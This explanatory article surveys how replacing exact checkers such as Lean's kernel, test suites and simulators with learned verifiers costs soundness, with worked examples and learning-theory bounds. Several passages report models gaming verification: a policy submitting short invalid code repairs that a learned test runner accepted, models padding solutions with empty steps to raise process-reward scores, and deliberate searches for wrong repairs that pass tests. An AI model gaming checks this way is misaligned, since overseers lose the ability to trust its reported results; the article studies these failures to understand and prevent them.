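# Soundness lost when exact checkers are replaced by learned approximations

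## Exact checkers, learned checkers and soundness

A checker is a program that determines whether a finished piece of work, such as a proof, a piece of software or a route for an aircraft, is correct. Proof assistants, test suites and simulators have done this for decades by applying fixed rules. Developers of AI systems now often replace the checker with a neural network trained to predict its verdicts. Others use the verdicts to train a model, then run the model without a checker. These substitutes are usually faster and cover more kinds of work, but a low average error cannot provide the guarantee, possible with fixed rules, that no incorrect work gets through.

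An *exact checker* uses fixed rules to decide whether an output meets a written specification. A *learned checker*, or learned verifier, is a model trained to predict whether an output is correct. Relative to a stated specification, a checker is *sound* if it never accepts an incorrect output and *complete* if it never rejects a correct one. A checker that rejects everything is trivially sound, and one that accepts everything is trivially complete.

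For a checker that falls short, two rates measure by how much. The *false-positive rate* is the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts, and the *false-negative rate* is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, write them as conditional probabilities:

ρ⁺ = P(accept | incorrect)  and  ρ⁻ = P(reject | correct)

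Accuracy combines false positives and false negatives into one number, which can hide a high false-positive rate. If 95 programs out of 100 are correct, a checker that accepts all 100 is 95% accurate and has a false-positive rate of 100%. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verify to Amplify* that a system can often recover from a wrongly rejected step by trying again, whereas later steps build on a wrongly accepted one. Most of the concern about learned checkers is therefore about false positives.

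### How exact checkers reach a verdict

A proof assistant is software for writing proofs in a formal language, and its *kernel* is the part that checks them. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In Lean, the assistant most popular with mathematicians, a person or an AI system usually writes a proof with *tactics*, commands that fill in logical steps automatically. The tactics produce a proof term, a complete record of the argument in a small core language. Lean treats a theorem as a type and its proof as a value of that type, much as a programming language treats 7 as a value of type integer. The kernel works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the theorem the user stated, unfolding definitions and carrying out computations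 as needed. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, this comparison determines whether a proof is valid. Lean's reference manual notes that bugs in tactics do not threaten soundness, because the kernel checks every term the tactics produce.

A test suite runs the program on particular inputs and compares each result with an expected one. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard rule for AI agents that repair bugs in real software, under which a repair earns a reward of 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise. Some of the required tests reproduce the reported bug and must go from failing to passing. The rest cover behaviour that already worked and must still pass. The result is exact for those tests but does not show what the program does on other inputs. This is one form of the *specification gap*, the difference between what a checker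 tests and what people want to be true.

A simulator's rules describe how a system changes from one moment to the next. To check a manoeuvre meant to keep two aircraft apart, a simulator starts from their positions and speeds, uses equations of motion to advance both by a fraction of a second, and repeats until the encounter ends. The manoeuvre passes if the resulting paths meet a fixed test, such as the aircraft never coming closer than some minimum distance. Each run checks one starting situation, so covering a wide range of encounters takes many runs.

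Exact checkers are programs and can have bugs. In July 2026 a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns sequences of whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the fault lay in the kernel's code for one kind of definition, not in the underlying theory, and that the developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a reduced version of the bug. Developers can trace an exact checker's wrong verdict to particular lines of code, but a neural network usually has no such line to correct.

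### Every input, or an average

A checker is sound if every output it accepts is correct. Measuring a checker on test cases supports the claim that, for an output drawn at random from a distribution D, the probability of a wrong verdict is at most ε. This bound permits wrong verdicts on particular outputs and does not limit errors under any other distribution.

Sudoku shows how much the two statements can differ. A completed grid is valid if every row, column and 3×3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once, and an exact checker tests all of them. Suppose a network instead learns from examples of valid grids and of valid grids with one cell changed. Changing one cell always repeats a digit in its row, because the row already held all nine digits. A rule that tests only rows and boxes therefore classifies every training example correctly. The full rule does too, so the data don't favour either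 one.

Suppose the network learns the rule that ignores columns. Every valid grid has 648 one-cell corruptions (81 cells, with eight wrong digits for each), and the network rejects them all. Its false-positive and false-negative rates on new examples of the same kind are both zero.

Swapping two cells in the same row and box of a valid grid leaves all nine digits in that row and box, but each of the two affected columns now has one digit twice and another missing. Each valid grid allows 81 such swaps, and the network accepts every resulting grid, a false-positive rate of 100%. More generally, each box has three rows of three cells, which makes 27 triples in the whole grid, and reordering the cells within any triple keeps the rows and boxes valid. A single valid grid therefore yields 6²⁷ arrangements, about 10²¹, and the network accepts them all, though nearly all have invalid columns.

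The measured error of zero was accurate, but it applied only to bad grids made in one way. When one-cell changes and swaps are mixed in proportion to their numbers, 648 to 81, the network's false-positive rate is one in nine.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it is now given, such as swapped grids instead of grids with one altered cell. Using a checker can itself cause the shift. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) consider a language model that learns from a verifier which step of its solution is faulty, replaces that step and tries again until the verifier accepts. After many such queries, its solutions may no longer resemble the training examples, so the original error bound does not cover the final solution. They propose a stricter goal, which is that on most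 problems the verifier accepts no faulty solution. This guarantee still depends on the distribution of problems but no longer on the distribution of solutions, though learning such a verifier can take far more data.

The inputs to a learned checker can shift in subject matter as well as style. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a language model acting as verifier did well on chemistry and physics questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, but its verdicts fell to near chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test across many disciplines. A single accuracy figure for that verifier would therefore mean little without knowing which questions it was tested on.

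A learned component can still be sound. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) studies small learned blocks, used with language models, that answer yes-or-no questions about people by following chains of statements. Tests at sizes up to a thousand could not show that a block is right at every size, so the researchers proved, for all 23 training runs that had learned the task, that the block never answers yes when the right answer is no. They also checked nine of the proofs in Lean. The proof method rejected all five of the other runs, which had failed to learn the task. One of these was right on all 3,000 random cases when it could run until it settled, but wrong on chains of four or more statements at the point where the system reads its answer. The proofs take the block's inputs as given, so how reliably the language model supplies them still has to be measured.

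Randomized algorithms can also have guarantees. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) defines a weaker soundness for algorithms that work from random samples, in which an answer of "true" is correct with probability at least 1 − Δ. The probability is over the algorithm's random samples, not the choice of input, so the bound holds for every input.

### Three kinds of replacement

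The most direct substitute for an exact checker is a separate learned one. A *discriminative verifier* outputs a verdict or score directly, while a *generative verifier* is a language model that writes out its reasoning first. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared the two. In one word problem, two streaming services cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for taking both. A proposed solution overlooked the word "each", priced the pair at $8 instead of $16 and reached a wrong total. The discriminative verifier scored it 0.999 out of 1. The generative verifier recomputed the price, found the error and gave a score of 0.0015, averaged over repeated written checks. The researchers chose this example to illustrate how written reasoning can help, so it doesn't show how often it does.

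A *process reward model* is a learned checker that scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores the whole response. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) treats the score as a measure of whether the step is correct, but notes that others use the term for models that estimate the chance of reaching the right answer. These measures can differ, since a correct step may not lead to the right answer and a solver may recover from a wrong step. Step scores help to locate errors, but someone has to label every step, and *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that models can raise such scores more easily, by padding a solution with wordy, empty steps.

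A *learned simulator* predicts what would happen, and the verdict is based on that prediction. Sun and colleagues built one for software agents. The agent still actually reads and edits files, because those operations take few resources and a mistake in simulating them would cause errors in everything that follows. When the agent runs a program, a language model predicts the printed output, the error messages and the exit code. Once the repair is finished, a second model, a learned checker, writes a predicted test report and assigns the reward. Engineers have long used similar stand-ins called surrogate models, which *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) describes as lightweight approximations of resource-intensive processes, fitted to past data.

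Developers can also use an exact checker throughout training and drop it afterwards. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* trains a *policy*, the model that produces the answers, proofs, code or plans, on rewards from an automatic check, such as an answer key, tests or a proof checker. The policy produces several responses to a problem, the check gives each a 1 or a 0, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded responses more likely. Gupta and Joshi trace the term to Tülu 3, a published training recipe, and the method's popularity to the DeepSeek-R1 model.

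A developer can keep a sound checker in place after training, and it will stop wrong outputs however poor the policy is. Without the checker, the only evidence that the next output is correct is the policy's record on earlier ones. A Sudoku solver trained with a checker but used without one might fill in 999 out of 1,000 grids correctly, and its user would have no sign of which grid was wrong.

Training a policy against a learned checker also risks *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its reward by exploiting the checker's errors instead of doing the task. This happened in one of Sun and colleagues' comparison runs, where the learned test runner gave verdicts without written reasoning. After about 20 training steps, the policy had begun to submit short, invalid repairs that the test runner marked as correct.

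### Why people replace exact checkers

One reason to replace an exact checker with a learned one is speed. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write Lean proofs. Their 64 parallel Lean workers take about 420 seconds to score 1,024 candidate proofs, roughly 40% of each training step, while a learned evaluator on graphics processors takes about 90 seconds. Their exact check also had a limit of 60 seconds per proof. When they reran timed-out proofs with a larger budget, 58.1% of those that reached a verdict were valid. An exact checker with a time limit can therefore miss valid proofs, which makes it less complete, but it remains sound.

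The kernel is probably not what makes this slow. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a new kernel with a machine-checked proof of its consistency. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, though not in the compiler it relies on. Con-leche checks Lean's whole mathematical library, 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds on eight threads. But it rechecks finished proof terms, whereas Milikic and colleagues' workers must first run the tactics that build them.

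For software, setting up the check takes more work than running it. Testing a repair means installing the project and everything it depends on inside a container, an isolated copy of a working system. Large-scale training needs many such containers, and many projects fail to build in one. Because Sun and colleagues did not require containers, they could assemble 16,600 tasks from 3,763 code repositories. The largest container-based collection in their comparison had 6,500 tasks from 1,429 repositories.

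In much of medicine, law and open-ended writing, no exact checker exists, because nobody has written a specification that a program could test. Using a learned checker there loses no soundness, so it should be compared with human review or with no check at all. Mathematics used to belong partly in this group. In 2025 Balcan and colleagues justified their work on learned verifiers by saying that language models were not good enough to solve complex problems in formal languages, and that even stating a problem formally could be hard. That has changed quickly. Hales reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines of Lean produced in 11 days. Speed and cost are now stronger reasons to use a learned checker in mathematics than the difficulty of formalization.

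## What exact checkers leave unchecked

An exact checker guarantees only what its specification covers, so a learned replacement can lose no more soundness than that. If the specification is wrong, the exact checker accepts the same wrong work every time. A formal theorem covers every case but may not be the one its author intended, while a test suite often checks the right behaviour on too few inputs.

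### What Lean certifies

Lean's kernel certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it does not check that the statement means what its author intended. For example, a function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type, so Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, sets x/0 equal to 0 for every number x. This causes no contradiction, because theorems such as x · (1/x) = 1 require x to be nonzero, but it changes what some statements mean. "There is a real number x with 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics, yet it is a theorem in Lean, proved by taking x = 0. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, but anyone who reads the theorem in the ordinary way will believe something false.

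Subtraction of natural numbers has a similar convention, under which 2 − 3 is 0. Karazoupis (2026) used it in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* to write a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The statement required only that a difference equal zero, not that two primes add up exactly to the target. Lean replaces negative differences with zero, so the primes 3 and 3 met the requirement for every even target from 6 upwards. Six kernel checks accepted the proof, although 3 and 3 add up to only one of the 999,998 targets tested, the number 6.

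A mistake can also make a statement false. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n ≥ 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample, and a sound kernel will never accept a proof of the statement. False statements waste a prover's time, but statements weaker than intended are more dangerous because people may believe the intended result when nobody has proved it.

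Sometimes the formal theorem covers only part of the advertised result. In October 2026 OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of its AI-generated theorems, and Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. The code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries, and OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more. In *ProofVMM*, Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) audited a collaborative project on fast integer multiplication in which five of ten goals were labeled "Proved". Three of those proofs established the full claim, and the other two covered special cases.

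### How often formal statements are wrong

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five collections of Lean problems that developers use to compare theorem-proving models. Including forks and subsets, the audit covers 13 versions with 10,318 problems. Some of its programs scan each statement for risky patterns, such as a division whose denominator might be zero. They then try to prove the missing condition from the statement's hypotheses, and report a problem only if they fail. Other programs search for counterexamples or for contradictory hypotheses, which make a theorem vacuously true.

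The audit produced 4,833 findings, of which 1,518 concerned division by zero. Most of those are warnings, since the denominator may be non-zero for a reason the program could not find. The programs proved a defect in 398 of all the findings. Half of these, 199, came from a single benchmark whose files declared axioms, which Lean accepts without proof and a prover could cite. Another 79 were counterexamples. The same problem can appear in several versions, so neither total gives an error rate for the benchmarks. The scans also cannot recognise a well-formed statement of the wrong theorem, such as a linear algebra exercise whose Lean version omitted the condition that the space is finite-dimensional.

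These defects changed the provers' scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 of the provably defective problems and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were unprovable, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. In another benchmark, many faulty statements were too weak, and correcting them lowered the pass rates.

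Many of these errors begin in the translation of ordinary mathematics into Lean. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks. Their own agent, built on GPT-5.2, produced Lean that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two language models used as judges accepted translations as faithful for only 57.7% of the 227. Human reviewers confirmed 54 of the 67 rejections, so at least 23.8% of the statements had compiled with the wrong meaning. Most of the agent's improvement in compiling came from giving it Lean's error messages, but the judges rejected nearly half of the additional translations that compiled.

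Newer models do much better. With one attempt per statement, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% of their translations accepted. A further review by language models attributed only 4 of their 54 rejections to translation errors and most of the rest to mistakes by the judges. This suggests that mistranslation is becoming rare for textbook material, though research mathematics often needs definitions that Mathlib does not yet contain.

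### Auditing proofs too long to read

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis with 17 million lines of Lean, more than anyone could read. Mickus and Petkevičius explain that a strange or useless intermediate lemma cannot make the final theorem false if the kernel accepts the complete proof. So people need to read only the final statement and the definitions its meaning depends on.

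For the Riemann hypothesis these were already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted them. The formal statement is that, for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s is not a negative even integer, and s ≠ 1, then Re(s) = 1/2.

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function and Re(s) is the real part of s. The condition s ≠ 1 deals with another of Lean's conventions. The zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean's version must return a value there. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers put this statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

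Four kernels accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled, that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that the official kernel accepted every module on replay. Nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, accepted the 61.6-gigabyte exported proof in 28 minutes on 80 threads, and con-leche, the verified kernel, took just over three minutes on 64. The fourth kernel, lean4lean, accepted the modules one by one, although five exceeded its step limit and passed only after Sutherland raised it.

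A false theorem could pass all these checks only if every kernel had a bug that let it through. Using several kernels became more important in 2026, when people found a series of bugs in Lean's kernels with the help of AI models. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to. Checking with several kernels is also getting harder as projects grow. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura warns that the current method of exporting proofs to outside kernels does not scale to that size.

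Checking a formal proof does not check a written proof published alongside it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Hansen (2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the company's written argument. The formal theorem stands either way, but Lean's acceptance of it is not evidence that the written proof is sound. Hansen also proves that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This result concerns all possible texts, so experts can still settle what a particular theorem should mean.

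### Programs that pass their tests

A wrong program can pass a test suite even when every test is correct. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers, and its only tests are (2, 5) and (1, 9). A program that always returns its second input passes both. It would fail if (7, 3) were added. For a fixed set of programs, adding a test can reduce the number that pass but never increase it. But most software has far too many possible inputs to test them all.

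Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, reviewed 33 studies of what passing tests shows about a repair. One of these, PatchDiff, examined 877 repairs by AI systems that had passed the required tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug reports from real software projects. Running all the developers' available tests showed that 68 were wrong. Comparing the repairs with the developers' own fixes on newly generated inputs found different behaviour in 260, including 215 that the developers' tests had not caught. Different behaviour is not always wrong, and when reviewers inspected 77 of these repairs, they judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Much software lacks written requirements detailed enough to settle such cases.

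A model can also deliberately search for a wrong repair that passes the tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a model to do this for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from two software projects, then compared the repairs that passed with the developers' fix on further inputs. In 11 tasks (22.4%), a repair passed the tests but behaved differently from the developers' fix. The first version of the study reported 28.6%, which Gupta and Joshi quote as 28.5%, but in three of those 14 tasks the only passing repairs were the correct fix. A stronger model raised the rate to 57.8%, averaged over three runs. In 21.8% of the tasks, the difference appeared on an input described in the bug report, which is stronger evidence that the repair was wrong.

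These figures count tasks with at least one such repair, so they are not false-positive rates for ordinary attempts. The two measures differ in Rajan's results for DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. Of 1,344 passing repairs from five leading models, language-model reviewers confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%. A deliberate search for wrong repairs that pass, with only one or two attempts per task, found them in 9 of 112 tasks, or 8%. Both counts are lower bounds, since the reviewers left out some doubtful cases and a longer search might find more.

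Tests can also be too strict. According to Rajan, an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Efforts to strengthen the tests can make this worse. In one such project, described by Wu and colleagues, 53 of the benchmark's 500 tasks received new tests that required incidental details of the developers' fix. Rule-based checkers of mathematical answers make similar mistakes when a correct answer is written in an unexpected form.

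A proved theorem about a program covers inputs that no test has tried. According to June 2026 slides on the Lean website, an AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for all data within a size limit. That theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged. The developers still need tests, or further theorems, to establish that the program makes files smaller and that other software can read the compressed files.

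### Wrong specifications and learned errors

People can find an error in a specification by reading it. Someone who notices that the Fermat statement allows zeros can add one condition, and the kernel can then check every proposed proof against the corrected version. The developers of the Sudoku network that ignored columns could train it on grids with bad columns, but this might also change its verdicts on other grids, so they would have to measure its error rates again.

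A learned checker's errors can also vary between inputs that mean the same thing. Zhang and colleagues found nine pairs of translations that Lean proved equivalent although a judge had graded them differently. Rajan asked a language model whether newly written tests would catch particular wrong repairs. It answered yes in 61 cases that running the tests could settle, and 30 of those answers were wrong. An exact checker would have treated equivalent statements alike, but a flaw in its specification affects everything checked against it, and a policy can exploit that flaw reliably until someone finds it.

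Repairing a specification once may not be enough. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) call a coding task valid if its tests accept every solution that meets the instructions and reject all others, which amounts to soundness and completeness. They repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks, and Rajan puts the work at 404 engineer-hours. Rajan later sampled 100 tasks and found 23 whose tests still accepted a wrong fix. Each of the 23 now has a new test that rejects the wrong fix and accepts the reference fix. New tests need checking too. In Rajan's main experiment, 65 of the 105 tests written by a language model failed on the correct fix. Running the tests on that fix was enough to expose the fault.

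The contrast with learned checkers is weakest when a specification is too long for anyone to read. Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The proof's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Many of them define the sporadic groups, which are exceptional cases that fit no general family. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. Errors in such a specification could be as hard to find by inspection as errors in a network's weights.

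People can still test a formal specification by proving things about it. Xena calls the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. The proof gives less protection against a definition that is too broad, because extra groups on the list would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove. A surprisingly easy proof can be a sign that a statement is too weak. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount that an AI system found a trivial proof for one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems because the Lean version was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed. For the simple groups, mathematicians could also test the definitions by proving that each one gives a group with the known number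 of elements.

People who cannot read a long specification may ask a language model to compare it with the original claim, and the guarantee then depends partly on a learned checker. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a study in which, when one model judged that a claim was fully formalized, it was wrong 17.9% of the time because the Lean statement was weaker than the claim. Another model made no such errors but recognised only 52.4% of the claims that were formalized. But a model reviewing a specification judges one fixed text, which other people and programs can check before anyone relies on it. A learned checker that replaces the kernel has to judge every new proof and could accept an error each time.

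## Learning a checker that never accepts an error

A modest number of labelled examples is enough to train a checker that is right about nearly all solutions of the same kind, but training one that never accepts an error can take vastly more. The number needed depends on what the examples contain and which rules the checker might have to learn.

Balcan and colleagues defined two kinds of verifier in their 2025 paper on learning verifiers. Both take a problem and a step-by-step solution, called a reasoning trace, and judge each step in turn. They accept the trace if they accept every step, and otherwise report the first step they reject. A *simple verifier* is accurate on traces drawn at random from a fixed distribution. For most problems, the stricter *trustable verifier* accepts no faulty trace.

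### Accuracy on random traces

Suppose training chooses from a finite set H of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. The learner receives m random traces from a distribution D, each with a label that gives its first faulty step or marks it as correct. It then picks any candidate that agrees with every label. To be at least 1 − δ sure that this candidate's error rate on D is no more than ε, the learner needs

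m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

In the proof, a candidate is bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad candidate agrees with the label of one random trace with probability at most 1 − ε, so it agrees with all m labels with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the probability that any of them agrees with all m labels is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

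For a million candidates and ε = δ = 0.01, the two logarithms are 13.82 and 4.61. Their sum divided by 0.01 gives about 1,842 traces. A trillion candidates would need only about 3,224. The formula is much less helpful for large neural networks. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so the formula requires about 1.1 trillion traces. Real networks often learn from far fewer traces, for reasons this argument does not capture.

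The guarantee also no longer holds when a language model retries after each rejection, because its traces no longer come from D. If a kind of faulty trace has a one-in-a-million probability under D, a sample of 1,842 traces would almost certainly contain no examples of it, so the verifier might wrongly accept it. A model that cannot solve the problem can finish only by producing a faulty trace that the verifier accepts. Repeated attempts also give the verifier more chances to make a mistake, even if every attempt comes from D.

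### Accepting no faulty trace

Balcan and colleagues get a stronger guarantee by assuming much more about the training data. They assume that a "gold-standard reasoner" supplies every correct trace for each training problem, and that there are only finitely many possible steps. The learner can then generate its own negative examples by listing every wrong step that could follow each correct beginning. If a problem has one correct solution of ten steps, and there are 1,000 possible steps, this gives 10 × 999 = 9,990 negative examples. Every faulty trace, up to its first wrong step, is on this list, so a candidate checker that rejects everything on the list accepts no faulty trace for that problem.

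Each training problem now tests a candidate against all possible traces, so the earlier proof and formula still hold with problems in place of traces. With a million candidates, 1,842 problems are enough to be 99% sure that the learned verifier accepts no faulty trace on at least 99% of new problems. Retrying is safe on those problems, no matter how strange the traces become. The guarantee doesn't limit what the verifier accepts on the other problems, which make up at most 1%.

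These assumptions are hard to meet in ordinary language. A step of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴ possible versions, far too many to list. The verifier also rejects a correct solution if the gold-standard reasoner left it out. If each problem has exactly one correct solution, a program can use a verifier this strict to find it, by trying every possible step until the verifier accepts one and then moving on to the next. When there are few possible steps, learning to verify in this way is therefore as hard as learning to solve.

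Most problems have many correct solutions, and a learner may see only one of them, picked at random, with no faulty examples. It can still be perfectly sound. It keeps every candidate that accepts all the training traces, and accepts a new trace only if all of those candidates do. The perfect candidate is always among them, so the combined verifier never accepts a faulty trace on any problem. But it may reject a great many correct ones. To accept at least a share 1 − η of the correct traces on all but a fraction ε of problems, the proof uses

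m = (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (ηε)

examples. This grows with |H| itself instead of its logarithm. With a million candidates and ε = δ = 0.01, accepting just half of the correct traces takes about 139 million examples.

No algorithm can avoid this growth for every set of candidates. Balcan and colleagues prove this with a single problem whose possible traces fall into |H| groups. Each candidate rejects one group and accepts the rest, and only one group is faulty. A correct trace rules out only its own group as the faulty one. With a million groups, 250,000 examples leave at least 750,000 groups unseen. A verifier that accepts half of the correct traces must accept roughly 250,000 of those unseen groups, so it accepts the faulty one with a probability of about one in three.

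For some sets of candidates, soundness requires far fewer examples. Suppose there are 20 rules of inference, of which an unknown subset is valid. Each of the 2²⁰ possible subsets is a candidate, so there are again about a million. A learner that accepts only the rules it has seen in correct solutions never accepts an invalid one, and the number of examples it needs grows with the number of rules rather than the number of candidates. This works because the set is *intersection-closed*, meaning that for any two candidates it also contains the one that accepts exactly what both accept.

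All of these guarantees require one candidate to be perfect. If none is, training can only approach the best one. For a simple verifier chosen from a million candidates, Balcan and colleagues' argument needs about 382,000 traces to come within one percentage point of the best candidate's error rate, and that rate may be high. In one of their examples the candidates are language models, so the soundness guarantee would require one of them to make no mistakes. That is unlikely given how often language models have misjudged translations and tests.

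### Learning from a solver that adapts

In *Verify to Amplify* (2026), Balcan and colleagues drop the assumption that traces come from a fixed distribution, but still assume that one of the candidate verifiers is perfect. Traces arrive one at a time in any order, and each may depend on the verifier's earlier verdicts. After every verdict, an expert reveals the first faulty step, if there is one. The paper counts false acceptances (soundness mistakes) and false rejections (completeness mistakes) separately over the whole sequence.

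If both kinds of mistake are allowed, the learner can follow the majority of the candidates that have been right so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, or 19 for a million candidates. A learner that must never accept a faulty step has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate rejects it. Each mistake may then eliminate only one candidate, so the total can reach |H| − 1, or 999,999 for a million candidates. The paper proves that some sets of candidates force any sound learner to make that many mistakes.

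Between these extremes, a developer can set a *soundness budget*, the number of false acceptances the learner may make. For any set of n candidates and a budget of k, the total number of mistakes need not exceed the largest m for which

C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,k+1) ≤ n,

where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. With a million candidates, this limit falls from 999,999 at k = 0 to 1,413 at k = 1 and 181 at k = 2.

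The improvement is even greater when each candidate rejects exactly one trace and accepts all the others. A perfectly sound learner may then need n − 1 mistakes, while a learner with a budget of one false acceptance makes only one, because it accepts everything until the expert points out the faulty trace. That trace was the only error to catch, so the saving would be worthless if accepting it once did serious harm. During training the harm may be small, because the expert corrects each verdict before anyone relies on it. For intersection-closed sets such as the inference rules, a budget doesn't help, because a perfectly sound learner already achieves the best possible total.

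The paper then combines the trained verifier with a generator that proposes one step at a time. If the verifier rejects a step, the generator tries again, and after too many failures the system answers "I don't know". On its own, a generator that proposes a correct next step half the time would produce a correct 20-step solution only about once in a million attempts. With a perfect verifier and up to 16 tries per step, it would succeed with at least 99% probability.

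With a learned verifier, the probability that the system returns a wrong solution is at most

ε · Mₛ / (Mₛ + M꜀),

where Mₛ and M꜀ are the limits on soundness and completeness mistakes and ε is the total error rate that the developer chose. Unlike the guarantee for simple verifiers, this bound holds despite retries, because the verifier trains on the traces that its own verdicts lead the generator to produce. If Mₛ is zero, the system never returns a wrong solution. Otherwise, the bound still needs new problems to come from the same distribution as the training problems.

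Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which training the verifier on recordings of a generator working with an expert gives a higher soundness error than training it interactively. Their generator behaves normally until the verifier rejects a correct step, then proposes one particular faulty step about half the time. The expert never rejects a correct step, so this behaviour never appears in the recordings. In a family of n such cases, a verifier trained on m recordings must either reject correct steps at a constant rate or have a soundness error of at least order n/m. Interactive training reduces the soundness error to about 1/m, ignoring logarithmic factors, with a completeness error of about n/m.

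This generator was designed to fail, and the constants in the lower bound are small, so the result does not predict how much a real system would lose. But it shows that a verifier trained on many recordings of a perfect expert may still be unprepared for the consequences of its own mistakes. Stored data can replace the live expert if it includes every correct solution to each training problem. A program can then look up the label for any step the generator proposes, so training remains interactive.

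### Letting a model propose and an exact test accept

A developer can avoid these difficulties by using the learned model only to propose answers and an exact test to accept them. A bad model then wastes time or leaves problems unsolved, but it cannot make the test accept a wrong answer. Lean's tactics and kernel already divide the work this way, as does LLM-Modulo, a framework in which language models propose plans and exact checkers test them. A learned checker can also filter proposals before the exact test. Its false negatives would lose some correct answers, but its false positives would only waste time.

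The idea is older than modern neural networks. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) studied *program checkers*, which test a program's output on the particular input the user cares about. A checker approves the output if the program is correct on all inputs, and very probably rejects the output if it is wrong. Neither guarantee depends on how the program works. A research grant abstract on Grantome describes program checking as a compromise between proving a whole program correct, which is hard, and testing it, which gives no mathematical guarantee.

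The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found an especially fast way to check matrix multiplication. Suppose a program claims that the product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices A and B is C. The checker picks a list r of 1,000 random zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results differ with probability at least one half. Repeating the check twenty times with fresh random lists reduces the chance of accepting a wrong C to less than one in a million. The twenty checks take about 60 million multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes a billion. The bound holds for every wrong C, including one produced by a neural network.

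Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train models to answer a question and then prove the answer to a fixed, hand-written verifier. The verifier may ask several rounds of questions before it decides, a procedure known as an *interactive proof*. Its soundness condition is that, for every input x, every wrong answer y and every possible prover P,

Pr[the verifier accepts y after questioning P] ≤ s,

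where s is a small number called the soundness error. The condition covers provers with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the verifier's code. How often the trained model can prove its answers is only an average over inputs. If it succeeds with probability β, its answers are correct with probability at least β − s.

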